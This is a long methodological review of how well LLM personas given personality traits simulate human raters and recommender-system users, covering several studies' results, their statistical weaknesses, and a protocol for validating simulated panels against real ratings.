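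Wigler and colleagues suggest that Han and colleagues found so little effect on behaviour because they used one-sentence prompts. This is plausible, but life stories can't test this explanation because they are still self-descriptions, only longer than questionnaire answers. A test would require giving the 1,000-word personas the card game and the moral dilemmas.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed and measured different things. Zhang and colleagues' table shows that the method matters a great deal. Most rater personas are prompts, so Han and colleagues' persona experiment is more relevant to them than the successful experiments with neurons or features.

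The task probably matters just as much. In the dictator game, the model could get its answer almost directly from the prompt, whereas being "compassionate" gives no clear guidance on whether to change one's mind about a moral dilemma. Rating tasks can be of either kind. A model can take "tends to find fault with others" as an instruction to give low scores, but a description of an anxious person doesn't imply any particular rating for a landscape painting, so the model may ignore the trait or fall back on a stereotype.

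Results also differ between models. Han and colleagues found opposite links between agreeableness and sycophancy in small and large models. Chen and colleagues found that the effects on reasoning were largest in a 7-billion-parameter model and much smaller in one twice that size. More capable models have since appeared, and they might follow personas more faithfully or exaggerate them more, so a researcher can't assume that a result carries over to a new model.

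The studies use different standards of success. Chen and colleagues count how many effects go in the right direction, and Yeh and colleagues compare the order of three correlations, so neither standard can detect an effect that is far too large.

### The right direction and the wrong size

Simulated personas can match people's average behaviour but exaggerate the effect of a trait. In an invented example of the dictator game, people give away $30 on average, and each additional standard deviation of agreeableness adds $2. Personas also give away $30 on average, but each additional standard deviation adds $10.

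| Agreeableness | People give | Personas give |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | $28 | $20 |
| Average | $30 | $30 |
| One standard deviation above average | $32 | $40 |

The personas' trait effect is five times too large, although their average and order are correct and they would pass a test that checked only the effect's direction.

Significance tests can make a realistic model look worse than one that exaggerates a trait's effect, because larger effects are easier to detect. Suppose that gifts also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about $20. Detecting the true effect of $2 with 80% probability takes almost 800 participants, while detecting the exaggerated effect of $10 takes fewer than 40. A study with 40 personas would therefore usually miss the effect in a model that matched the human effect exactly, but detect it in a model that exaggerated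 it fivefold.

Comparing the size of trait effects requires people and personas to do the same task, with trait scores in the same units. Wigler and colleagues come closest to this. In the personas' life stories, more emotional personas swung more between positive and negative episodes (a correlation of .30). In the real conversations, more emotional people also varied more in mood from one partner to the next (.17). The direction is the same, but as with the questionnaire studies, the stronger correlation in personas doesn't prove a larger trait effect. The coding models agreed with one another less about the conversations than about the stories, which may account for some of the gap.

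## Simulated ratings compared with those of real raters

Very few researchers have had people with measured traits and their simulated counterparts rate the same items. Furuhashi and colleagues come closest to doing this, in their work with Japanese students.

### Six models with and without personality traits

The students answered seven multiple-choice biology questions with 37 answer options in total. A language model had written feedback for each option in six styles, producing 222 pieces of feedback. One style gave only indirect hints, while another covered everything a student needed to reach the right answer. Students kept answering a question until they got it right and rated the feedback they received along the way. The 321 students produced 4,478 evaluations, each with six scores from 1 to 3.

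In the first experiment, six models rated all 222 pieces of feedback. Without personality traits, the prompt told the model to respond as the student who had received the feedback, and the researchers averaged three runs. With traits, they drew 20 students' personality profiles at random for each piece of feedback and ran each profile once. They then averaged the scores for each combination of style and criterion, which gave 36 averages to compare with the students' own:

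| Model | Mean absolute error, no traits | Mean absolute error, traits | Rank correlation, no traits | Rank correlation, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.393 | 0.294 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.434 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.456 | 0.382 | 0.532 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.563 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.274 | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.242 | 0.221 | 0.057 | 0.158 |

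With traits, the error fell for all six models, from 0.36 to 0.28 on average. The rank correlation rose for three models and fell for three, and its average hardly changed, from 0.43 to 0.42.

Some of the changes in rank correlation are probably due to chance. With only 36 averages to rank, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. In a second experiment, the researchers again used a prompt without traits but selected different evaluations, and the same models' correlations differed by up to 0.08 from those in the first. The changes for GPT-5 and the two Qwen models are therefore too small to mean much. The changes for the two Gemini models are harder to dismiss, and they go in opposite directions. If adding traits can help one version of a model and harm another, neither result is a reliable guide to the next version.

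### Why the error fell

The drop in error does not show that the traits worked, because the profiles came from a random sample of students, and trait effects roughly cancel out in such a group's average.

A likelier explanation is that the models' scores were already too high without the traits. In the second experiment, using the prompt without traits, Furuhashi and colleagues found 387 cases across the six models in which a model's score differed from the students' average by a point or more. The model's score was higher in 372 of them.

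If a model always answers 3 on a three-point scale, its answers can only move down, so almost anything that makes them vary will bring its average closer to the students'. Suppose the students give a piece of feedback 2.2 on average and the model gives it a 3 every time, an error of 0.8. With 20 personality profiles, the model answers 3 twelve times and 2 eight times, which lowers its average to 2.6 and halves its error. Twenty profiles unrelated to personality, such as descriptions of the students' favourite foods, might have reduced the error as much.

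The prompts also differed in ways other than the traits. Only the trait prompt told the model that it was a first-year high school student in Japan and that its personality affected how it reacted emotionally to feedback. Either instruction could make a model give lower ratings even without the trait profile.

The larger number of runs with traits probably matters less. Each of the 36 averages combines ratings of 37 pieces of feedback, so each average covers 111 ratings without traits and 740 with them. If chance moves a single rating by 0.3 points, it moves an average by about 0.03 without traits and 0.01 with them, much less than the 0.18 by which Gemini 3.5 Flash's error fell.

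However, a general drop in scores cannot explain everything, because subtracting the same amount from every average leaves the ranking unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ranking of the feedback also became much closer to the students' ranking. The traits may have contributed to this change, but so may the instruction to be a Japanese teenager.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) had already found that error can fall without a better fit, using older models and no personality traits. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, facts about real annotators, such as their age, gender and, in some datasets, political attitudes. The models then predicted how each annotator had rated a text. On a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, the personal details reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the share of variance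 that the predictions explained fell by 0.01. For the politeness of emails, the error fell by 0.05 and the explained variance by 0.02. On a smaller toxicity dataset, the explained variance rose by 0.06, but most of that gain came from one Llama 2 model that had done badly without the details.

### A different idea of good feedback

Some of the gap between the models' ratings and the students' has nothing to do with personality. Of the 372 cases in which a model scored feedback much too high, 153 involved the style that tried to cover everything. The models also gave higher scores to feedback with arrows and symbols. They may overrate long, complete explanations that a fifteen-year-old would find hard to get through.

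In the equation for a simulated rating, this is an error in item quality, which is the same for every persona, so varying how agreeable the personas are does not correct it. Subtracting a constant does not correct it either, because the models overrate one style more than the others and so get the ranking wrong.

The models' stated reasons do not show whether the models rate as a student would. Qwen3-VL 32B's stated reason for one trustworthiness score was that the explanation was consistent with the teacher's, but the experiment included no teacher's explanation.

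### Predicting individual students

The second experiment matched each simulated rating to a student who had given a real one. The models received that student's personality profile, either as 70 questionnaire answers or as five trait scores. Some prompts added the student's answers to a survey about biology and the use of AI, and others used only the survey answers.

When the models saw no examples of a student's own ratings, the correlation between simulated and real ratings was around 0.1 for many of them, or about 1% of the variance. Information about the student often helped, but no single kind helped every model. When ratings were averaged across students, the larger models tended to rank the feedback most accurately with no information about the students, even though the profiles now described the students whose ratings were being simulated.

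The individual correlations rose in every case when the prompt also included six of the student's evaluations of feedback on other questions. The highest, 0.479, came from Gemini 3.5 Flash when the prompt included both these evaluations and the questionnaire answers.

That is a large improvement, but little of it may come from modelling the student's own taste. The correlation pools all students, pieces of feedback and criteria, so a model can score above zero just by rating good feedback higher, and can do better still by mostly predicting 3s for a student who nearly always gives them. Furuhashi and colleagues also report no shuffled-trait control, so it is unclear whether the right student's 70 personality answers helped more than someone else's would have.

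### Learning from a rater's past judgments

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) made both of the missing comparisons, but for past judgments rather than traits. In the study, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful or more harmless one, or said they had no preference. They made 4,200 judgments and afterwards watched replays of their own sessions, explaining their reasons aloud.

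The researchers then gave a model between one and eight of an annotator's past judgments, with or without the reasons, and had it predict that annotator's judgments of new pairs. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no information about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
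| Model with past judgments, average of 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

He and colleagues tested whether the examples conveyed something about the individual by comparing these predictions with ones based on other annotators' examples. Predictions based on the person's own examples were better by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. For harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it reached 4 points with eight, as one would expect if the model was learning about the person.

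The advantage is real but small, and the much simpler method of always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer did about as well as the average simulation. It was slightly better for harmlessness and slightly worse for helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The best of the 64 simulation set-ups clearly beat this method, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results, so some of its lead is probably luck.

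The choice of examples may have made the models' predictions less accurate. Annotators had no preference in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons, but the researchers gave the models roughly equal numbers of examples with and without a preference, so the examples didn't show how often each person was undecided. The models predicted "no preference" only 10% to 20% of the time.

He and colleagues also point out that when an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulations were right about 36% of the time, whereas a method that predicts the majority's answer would always be wrong. However, 36% is only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. The annotators who disagreed with the others most often were also the hardest to simulate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use simulated raters to learn about minority opinions.

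Adding annotators' reasons to their judgments improved the predictions more than anything else the researchers added, by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. Explaining a judgment took an annotator about five minutes, compared with less than one minute to make it. Records of clicks and pauses took no extra time to collect, but adding them to the judgments made the predictions worse.

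### Why past ratings tell a model more than traits do

A past rating reflects everything that makes a rater strict or lenient, while a trait score covers only the part connected with that trait. The difference is large even with favourable assumptions about personality. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate at .20 with agreeableness. Suppose also that chance and personal taste together shift each rating by 0.8, and that the quality of the items is known. The correlation between the leaning and the average of n past ratings is then:

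0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.8² / n)

| What the model knows about the rater | Correlation with the rater's leaning |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .20 |
| All five traits, if they explain 6% to 22% of the variance | .24 to .47 |
| One past rating | .53 |
| Six past ratings | .84 |

With these numbers, a single past rating is more informative about a person's severity than a complete Big Five profile. Traits are still useful when a rater has not rated anything yet, or when the research question is about personality. Past ratings exist only for real people who have already rated something similar, so a researcher can't use them to create a panel of invented raters.

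Hu and Collier examined ten datasets of ratings, mostly of social media posts, and found that the annotators' recorded characteristics accounted for 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance, and for less than 5% in seven of the ten. Differences between the texts explained far more, over 70% in one dataset. None of the datasets included personality, and Hu and Collier suggest that it might account for some of the remaining variance. In the medical school interviews, however, agreeableness accounted for only about 1%.

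Their models used personal details well only when those details strongly predicted the answers. For American voters, background and political attitudes explained 72% of the variance in presidential votes. Across 21 survey questions, Tulu 2 70B, one of the best models, captured about 81% of the variance that a regression on the same details could explain. When the regression explained less than 10%, however, the models' predictions often explained none. These models all date from 2023, and newer ones may use weak clues better. But if a trait accounts for 1% of the variance in ratings, even using it perfectly would barely improve the match to individuals.

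### Personas that disagree consistently

Short character sketches can make simulated raters disagree consistently. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2025) used 1,000 descriptions from PersonaHub, such as a retiree near Auckland who often has Sunday barbecues with the neighbours. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B took on each persona and judged whether 571 social media posts were toxic.

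Agreement with the human majority varied much more between the 1,000 personas than between 1,000 runs without a persona. When the researchers ran selected personas another 30 times each, the personas that had agreed most with the majority nearly always agreed most again. Personas therefore add lasting differences between raters, whereas raising the temperature does not.

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether personas differ in the same ways as people. They added the word "black" or "conservative" to otherwise neutral personas and compared the results with known differences between human annotators. Black annotators, for instance, rate anti-Black posts as more toxic than white annotators do, and conservative annotators are less likely to rate them as toxic. The average ratings of the two groups of personas differed by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The only significant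 result was Qwen's difference on anti-Black posts, which was in the same direction as the human difference. Mistral's was in the opposite direction.

The personas that rated most like the human majority also differed between the two models. With Mistral, the closest personas were often appreciative people who offered or sought advice, and the furthest were often competitive or against something. With Qwen, critical and sceptical personas were closest and helpful ones were further away. These descriptions resemble the two ends of agreeableness, so a researcher who tested only Mistral could have concluded that agreeable personas are more realistic raters, and one who tested only Qwen could have concluded the opposite. Neither conclusion would show how traits affect human ratings, because the personas had no trait scores and did not represent particular annotators.

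### Predicting a group without simulating its members

A researcher who needs only a group's ratings can skip the panel and ask the model for the distribution of answers, for example "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used this method with most of the 45 models they tested on 20 datasets of human answers, which ranged from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. They scored each prediction roughly as follows:

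score = 100 × (1 − distance between prediction and human answers / distance between equal shares and human answers)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Suppose 60% of people give a piece of feedback a 3, 30% give it a 2 and 10% give it a 1. A prediction of equal shares for the three ratings has a distance of 0.27. A model that predicts 76%, 20% and 4% has a distance of 0.16, which is 40% smaller, so it scores 40.

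The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about the same on average, at 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than a prediction of equal shares. Larger models generally did better, but giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

Ratings of jokes were among the hardest to predict, and even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every rating an equal share. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training stops models from expressing unusual views. The score may also be part of the reason. If people's taste in jokes is so divided that every rating is about equally common, the equal-shares guess is already nearly right, so it is very hard to improve on.

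They also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but it helped less as people disagreed more, and it made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. A tuned model tends to put too much weight on one answer, which does little harm when most people give that answer. It is a bigger problem for researchers simulating opinions of art, who usually want to know how opinions differ.

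Predictions also got worse when the models answered for a specific group instead of the whole population. The drop was 1.3 to 4.6 points for the five leading models, and across types of group it ranged from 1.2 points for gender to 9.9 for religious practice. The researchers had chosen the questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller. They did not test personality groups, but there is little reason to expect those to be easier to predict, because so little has been published on how anxious people, for example, rate things.

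### When a model supplies both the traits and the preferences

Traits appear to be far more useful in Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*. The task is to predict which of four options a user would choose, from five preferences that the user has expressed about other subjects. For example, someone who likes to stand in the crowd at concerts will presumably want a front-stage pass at a festival. The table shows how often each model chose the right option with no preferences, with five preferences reflecting a mixture of traits, and with five that all reflected the trait behind the right answer:

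| Model | No preferences | Mixed traits | Same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.8% | 29.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 61.5% | 99.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, not real people, wrote the 1,200 preferences and questions to express high or low levels of each trait. A model then assigned trait scores to the preferences and the answer options. Each "user" is a set of five preferences with the same label, and the right answer is the option written to fit that trait, so a model can succeed by recognising which trait the preferences share. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose correctly 97.8% of the time when it saw only the trait labels and scores, not the text of the preferences or options.

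The researchers also decided in advance how neuroticism affects choices. In their scoring rules, they assumed that anxious people choose safety, such as a three-hour wait between flights, and that calm people accept a 45-minute connection to save time. This is plausible, but the test cannot show whether it is true, because the models would score just as well if real travellers did the opposite. The test of the hundred synthetic art annotators had the same limitation.

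Accuracy close to 100% is a sign that the data do not describe real people. If two options are equally popular and being high or low on a trait correlates at .20 with the choice between them, a prediction based on the trait is correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

Zhao and colleagues gave 15 people a Big Five test, then asked them questions written for their own dominant trait. Participants preferred the option meant to match that trait 91% of the time. But nobody without the trait answered the same questions, and participants also saw a stated preference that pointed to the matching option. If 91% of introverts had also chosen the option written for extraverts, that option would just be a popular one. Asking people at both ends of each trait the same questions, without the stated preference, would have shown whether their choices differed.

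## Simulated users compared with records of what people did

Online shops and film sites have records of real people's choices, which the PACIFIC test lacked. Some researchers who work on recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or films to show each customer, now build simulated users from these records. But the records rarely include personality scores.

Researchers want simulated users because both of the usual ways to test a recommender have drawbacks. Testing it on an old log is cheap, but the log contains no reactions to items the site never showed. An A/B test, which gives different customers different versions of the site, measures real reactions, but it is expensive, and a bad version annoys customers.

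*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Agent4Rec, a simulator in which GPT-3.5 played 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. Each agent had a summary of one person's tastes and three traits, none of them from the Big Five, calculated from that person's log: activity (how many films they rated), conformity (how close their ratings were to the average) and diversity (how many genres they covered).

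In one test, each agent saw 20 films and had to identify the ones its human counterpart had rated. The reported accuracy and recall imply that the agents picked about 11 films when ten were correct and about nine when only two were. Simulated users that behave this way would accept nearly as many items from a bad recommender as from a good one.

### What a log reveals about personality

Records of what people did reveal little about their Big Five traits. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire compared a year of bank records with the BFI-10 scores of 2,193 people. A model trained on the records predicted the Big Five with an average correlation of .15, or about 2% of the variance, and openness was the hardest to predict (.12). Much spending goes on bills, groceries or other people, so it reflects little of the buyer's own tastes. In *Inferring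 psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich and Centellegher (2021) also used the timing and variety of purchases, but predicted only extraversion and neuroticism with reasonable accuracy.

Reviews contain more clues to personality than payments do. In *Improving Recommendation Systems with User Personality Inferred from Product Reviews*, Lu and Kan (2023) used a commercial language-analysis tool to score Amazon reviewers' personalities, because the reviewers' identities are confidential and so researchers can't send them questionnaires. Adding the scores improved recommendations by 3% to 28%, but that doesn't show that the scores measure personality, since they could carry other useful information from the reviews. In the paper's example, an agreeable customer mildly dislikes a shampoo's smell and a neurotic one complains that the bottle arrived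 open and leaking, though a calm customer might also complain about a leaking bottle.

A few rating logs come with personality questionnaires. Karumur, Nguyen and Konstan (2016), in *Exploring the Value of Personality in Predicting Rating Behaviors*, measured the traits of 1,840 MovieLens users who had given 985,918 ratings. Only agreeableness affected how high people rated. Highly agreeable users gave only 0.08 stars more overall than very disagreeable ones, but 0.4 to 0.6 stars more in eight of the 102 film categories tested. The larger figures are probably too high, because the disagreeable group had only 65 users and the researchers picked out the significant results from 510 tests.

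The two groups were at least four points apart on a seven-point scale, so the overall effect per standard deviation must be well below 0.08 stars. This is smaller than the 0.1-point effect found among estate agents and interviewers, which would make sense if agreeable people are lenient mainly towards people they deal with face to face.

### How PUB builds a shopper

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PUB*, tried to simulate Amazon customers using Big Five traits. They started with a public collection of 571 million interactions and kept only users and items with at least 20 interactions each. They used each person's earlier purchases to build the simulated shopper and the later ones to test it.

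PUB first summarises the earlier purchases in statistics such as how often the person buys, in which categories and at what prices. To measure regularity, it places each purchase on a circle that represents a repeating period, such as a month, and averages the positions. If someone always buys on the same day of the month, the average lies on the edge of the circle, and if the purchases are spread evenly, it lies at the centre. PUB then adds product titles, descriptions and prices, and a language model infers the five trait scores using fixed rules. Each of the signs it looks for can easily have another cause:

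| Trait | Signs PUB looks for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | purchases in varied categories, metaphors in reviews | shopping for a whole family |
| Conscientiousness | regular purchases, reviews of similar length, how far ratings differ from category averages | a monthly order of cat food |
| Extraversion | words such as "we" and "gift" | Christmas |
| Agreeableness | positive, polite reviews | good products |
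| Neuroticism | negative emotion that varies a lot | a few faulty products |

Finally, an agent with this profile repeatedly chooses one item from a list of ten. The list contains the next item the person bought and nine random items from outside their history.

Ma and colleagues compared the agent's choices with the real purchases using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. The average was 0.31. If each set contains n different items and they share m of them, the similarity is m / (2n − m). An agent that picks correctly 47 times out of 100 would therefore score 47 / 153, or 0.31, while random picks would be right 10 times and score 10 / 190, or 0.05.

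### Why correct picks do not validate the traits

Being right 47% of the time is much better than chance, but the trait scores may have contributed nothing, because the profile also included the person's shopping patterns. If someone has bought guitar accessories for years and the list contains guitar strings and nine random products, an agent can choose the strings without knowing whether the person is an extravert.

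Five trait scores are unlikely to help much in predicting which of ten products a person will choose. The largest difference in viewing that Karumur and colleagues found among MovieLens users was that dramas made up four percentage points more of what highly open people watched than of what less open people watched. A preference that slight would rarely be enough to identify the chosen product.

Ma and colleagues report no results for a version of PUB that had the same history but no trait scores, so their paper doesn't show how much the scores added. The closest comparison is with RecAgent, another simulator based on a language model. RecAgent gave its users random ages, genders and occupations, so PUB also had the advantage of real information about each customer. PUB did better for customers with longer histories. The paper attributes this to more accurate personality modelling, but a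 longer history would also help an agent that ignored personality.

Ma and colleagues also did not compare the inferred traits with a questionnaire, so some of their findings about personality may only reflect the rules that produced the scores. For example, they were surprised that people high in openness received less accurate recommendations, but PUB gives high openness scores to people who buy from many categories, whose purchases are harder to predict whatever their personality.

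PUB's average neuroticism score was well below its averages for the other traits, and the paper concludes that Amazon reviewers tend to be less emotionally stable. This appears to be a mistake, because low neuroticism means greater emotional stability under standard scoring. The paper mentions no reversed scale, and its rule links neuroticism to volatile negative emotion, which is the usual direction. The low average may not be evidence about reviewers' personalities at all, since average neuroticism was also far below average conscientiousness in the German reference sample for the BFI-10.

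PUB may still be useful for comparing recommenders, since they performed similarly on simulated and real data. But recommenders that rely on similarities between customers generally did worse on the simulated data, while those that rely on popularity or the order of purchases did better, so a company using the simulated data to choose between the two kinds could pick the wrong one.

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, checked inferred traits against a questionnaire. In their simulator, a model proposes five personas for each person, each with an age, an occupation and Big Five traits. The simulator keeps the persona that leads the model to rate the person's own films highest relative to other people's. With 50 films per person, the inferred traits differed from the questionnaire scores by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bougie and Watanabe consider this reasonably accurate,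 but they don't compare it with guessing the average for everyone. If the real scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, that guess would have an average error of 0.16.

SimUSER also predicted ratings better with personas than without. On MovieLens, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 stars with personas and 0.58 without. But the version without personas also lacked the summary of the person's tastes, and that could easily account for the whole difference.

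### When a trait changes something it shouldn't

A trait taken directly from the log can still have effects that its designers did not intend. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the activity trait in both Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Activity is supposed to determine only how long a simulated user keeps browsing, not what the user likes.

They took users with low activity and changed the setting to high, leaving their tastes and other traits the same. Each user saw up to five pages of four items, with the best matches first. With high activity, the simulated users accepted more items on the same pages, and the items they accepted were less similar to their descriptions. They also reported much more satisfaction with the recommender, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the MovieLens results:

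| Simulator and activity | Half the films match the user's taste | One film in ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, low | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec, high | 7.44 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, low | 4.85 | 3.89 |
| SimUSER, high | 7.12 | 6.03 |

In both simulators, active users shown mostly unsuitable films were happier than inactive users shown a much better list. Agent4Rec's inactive users nearly always left after the first page, so they saw only the best matches, yet they gave the recommender about 3 out of 10. The model may be treating long browsing as a sign of enjoyment.

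Changing conformity or diversity raised satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.9 points across the two simulators and two datasets (the second dataset was Amazon CDs), while changing activity raised it by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Kim and colleagues call the smaller changes marginal, but 0.9 points is about as much as SimUSER's satisfaction dropped when the share of suitable films in the list fell from half to one in ten.

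Real people who rate more films give lower ratings on average. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of users, was −0.366 in MovieLens, so the more active user had the lower average rating in about 68% of pairs, ignoring ties. For Amazon CDs, τ was only −0.069, and the more active user had the lower average in about 53% of pairs.

Kim and colleagues conclude that active people have stricter standards. But people who watch hundreds of films may instead run out of ones they expect to love, and rate the rest lower. If so, real active users also accept poorer matches, as the simulated ones do. The human data are therefore better evidence against the simulated users' rise in satisfaction than against their wider choice of films, though a film rating doesn't measure satisfaction with a whole visit.

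### A standard taken from the user's own history

Kim and colleagues' repair, PQA, gives each simulated user a fixed standard for judging a page. The standard is the average number of the user's five favourite categories that an item in their history belongs to, with more weight given to recent sessions. For each new page, PQA averages the same count over the page's items and divides the result by the user's standard.

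Suppose a user's past films each belonged to an average of 1.5 of the user's favourite categories. A page that averages 1.2 has a ratio of 0.8, which counts as normal for MovieLens, while a page that averages 0.9 has a ratio of 0.6, which is below standard. The prompt includes this label and an instruction not to let the user's activity level affect the judgement of the page. Even an inactive user browses one more page after a good one, and any user leaves after two poor pages in a row.

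With PQA, active users browsed fewer poor pages and their satisfaction rose less. The rule about two poor pages guarantees part of this improvement, so the improvement is weak evidence that the simulated users behave more like people. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how human the behaviour seemed. Agent4Rec's score for MovieLens rose from 3.57 to 4.15 out of 5, but both the behaviour and the ratings came from language models.

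In a better test, the researchers trained a recommender further on the simulated users' choices, then measured how high it ranked the items that real people went on to choose. PQA improved the ranking score in all eight comparisons, though often only slightly. For Agent4Rec on MovieLens, the score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.282 to 0.305 for inactive users, but only from 0.2945 to 0.2950 for active users. In that case, PQA helped mainly by stopping inactive users from leaving too early, and hardly at all by stopping active users from accepting poor matches.

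### What this means for personality traits

Big Five traits may not cause the same problem. Describing someone as a very active viewer comes close to telling the model to keep browsing, while describing someone as agreeable does not. But a persona's trait can change judgements it was not supposed to affect, and researchers who check only the intended effect will miss this.

Such side effects are also harder to recognise with the Big Five. The simulators' designers had decided that activity should affect only browsing, so any change in taste was an error. Agreeableness is broader, and it could reasonably affect which films people choose, how many they rate and how high they rate them. *Different strokes for different folks*, Karumur's summary of the MovieLens research, reports that less agreeable people rate more films and give lower ratings. A simulated user who becomes less active when the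 prompt makes them more agreeable may therefore be realistic.

This can be checked for films using data from GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, which has published the measured traits and film ratings of 1,834 users. A researcher could give simulated users these people's trait scores and see whether the ratings of the most and least agreeable differ by about 0.08 stars or by several times as much. The dataset records emotional stability instead of neuroticism, so a 7 means very calm. Anyone who enters that score in a prompt as neuroticism will simulate the calmest users as the most anxious.

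## How to test and correct a panel of simulated raters

A researcher could test simulated film ratings against the GroupLens data without recruiting anyone. To test simulated ratings of feedback, artworks or chatbot replies, the researcher usually has to collect human ratings first.

### Collecting the ratings

The study starts with real raters, who fill in a Big Five questionnaire before they see the items. They then rate the same items the personas will rate, with the same instructions, including who will see the ratings and what depends on them.

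Some raters should rate some items again a few weeks later to show how much ratings vary by chance. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After they subtracted each question's average answer, 61% of the remaining variance was stable and 39% was noise.

Before simulating anyone, the researcher sets aside perhaps half the items, tries out prompts on the rest, and looks at results for the reserved items only once, at the end. Otherwise a prompt can look good because it happens to suit the items used to choose it. The same thing happens with fine-tuning. One model that Ahn and colleagues tested explained 7.6% of people's differences from the average in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones.

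The model then rates every item several times as each of the real raters.

### How many raters

The number of people depends on the size of the trait effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

| Correlation between trait and leniency | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| .30 | 85 |
| .20 | 194 |
| .15 | 346 |
| .10 | 783 |

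An unreliable questionnaire increases the number of raters a study needs. If agreeableness itself correlates .20 with leniency, and people's scores on a ten-item test correlate only .56 from one occasion to the next, the correlation between the measured score and leniency drops to about .15 (.20 × √.56). The researcher then needs 346 raters instead of 194. Adding a few minutes of questions per person can reduce the number needed by up to 150.

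A study also needs fewer raters if each person rates more items. With the figures used earlier (leanings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and chance and taste shifting each rating by 0.8), it needs about 294 raters if each rates five items and about 219 if each rates 20. It would need 194 if their leanings were known exactly.

Even 194 raters give only a rough estimate of the trait effect. If the true effect is 0.1 points per standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. That is precise enough to reject a panel whose effect is 0.5, but not to tell whether 0.1 or 0.15 is more realistic.

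More simulated raters can't make up for too few real ones. Ten thousand personas would give an almost exact estimate of the simulated effect but leave the human effect as uncertain as before. They can also make a wrong average look precise. Suppose a model's average rating is 0.2 points too high and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of 16 people would typically be off by the same amount (0.8 / √16 = 0.2), so the model's average is about as accurate as theirs, however many personas it simulates. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a method for estimating this equivalent number of people from data, and finds that it depends on how far the simulated answers differ from the human ones.

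### What to compare

The researcher compares the people with the personas on the reserved items. They fit the same regression of ratings on trait scores to each group and compare the slopes to check the trait effect. They measure the spread between raters by how much raters' average ratings differ within each group, after removing noise. They check the ordering of the items with a rank correlation between the items' average human and simulated ratings.

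A model can get close to most people's individual ratings without any information about them, so before comparing individuals, the researcher should subtract each item's average human rating from both the human and the simulated ratings. If Aiko gives a 1 to feedback that averages 2.2, her persona should also tend to rate that feedback below 2.2. When Ahn and colleagues scored four sets of published simulations this way, the simulated differences from the average explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in the real ones. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

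These numbers mean little without something to compare them with, so the study also needs three other sets of predictions.

In the **no-persona** condition, the model rates the items with the same instructions but no description of the rater. In one of the datasets, adding everything known about each person raised the explained variance from 0.1% to 4.4%, and demographic details alone raised it to 2.2%. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found even less benefit in a large collection of psychology experiments, where personal details changed the accuracy of predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model.

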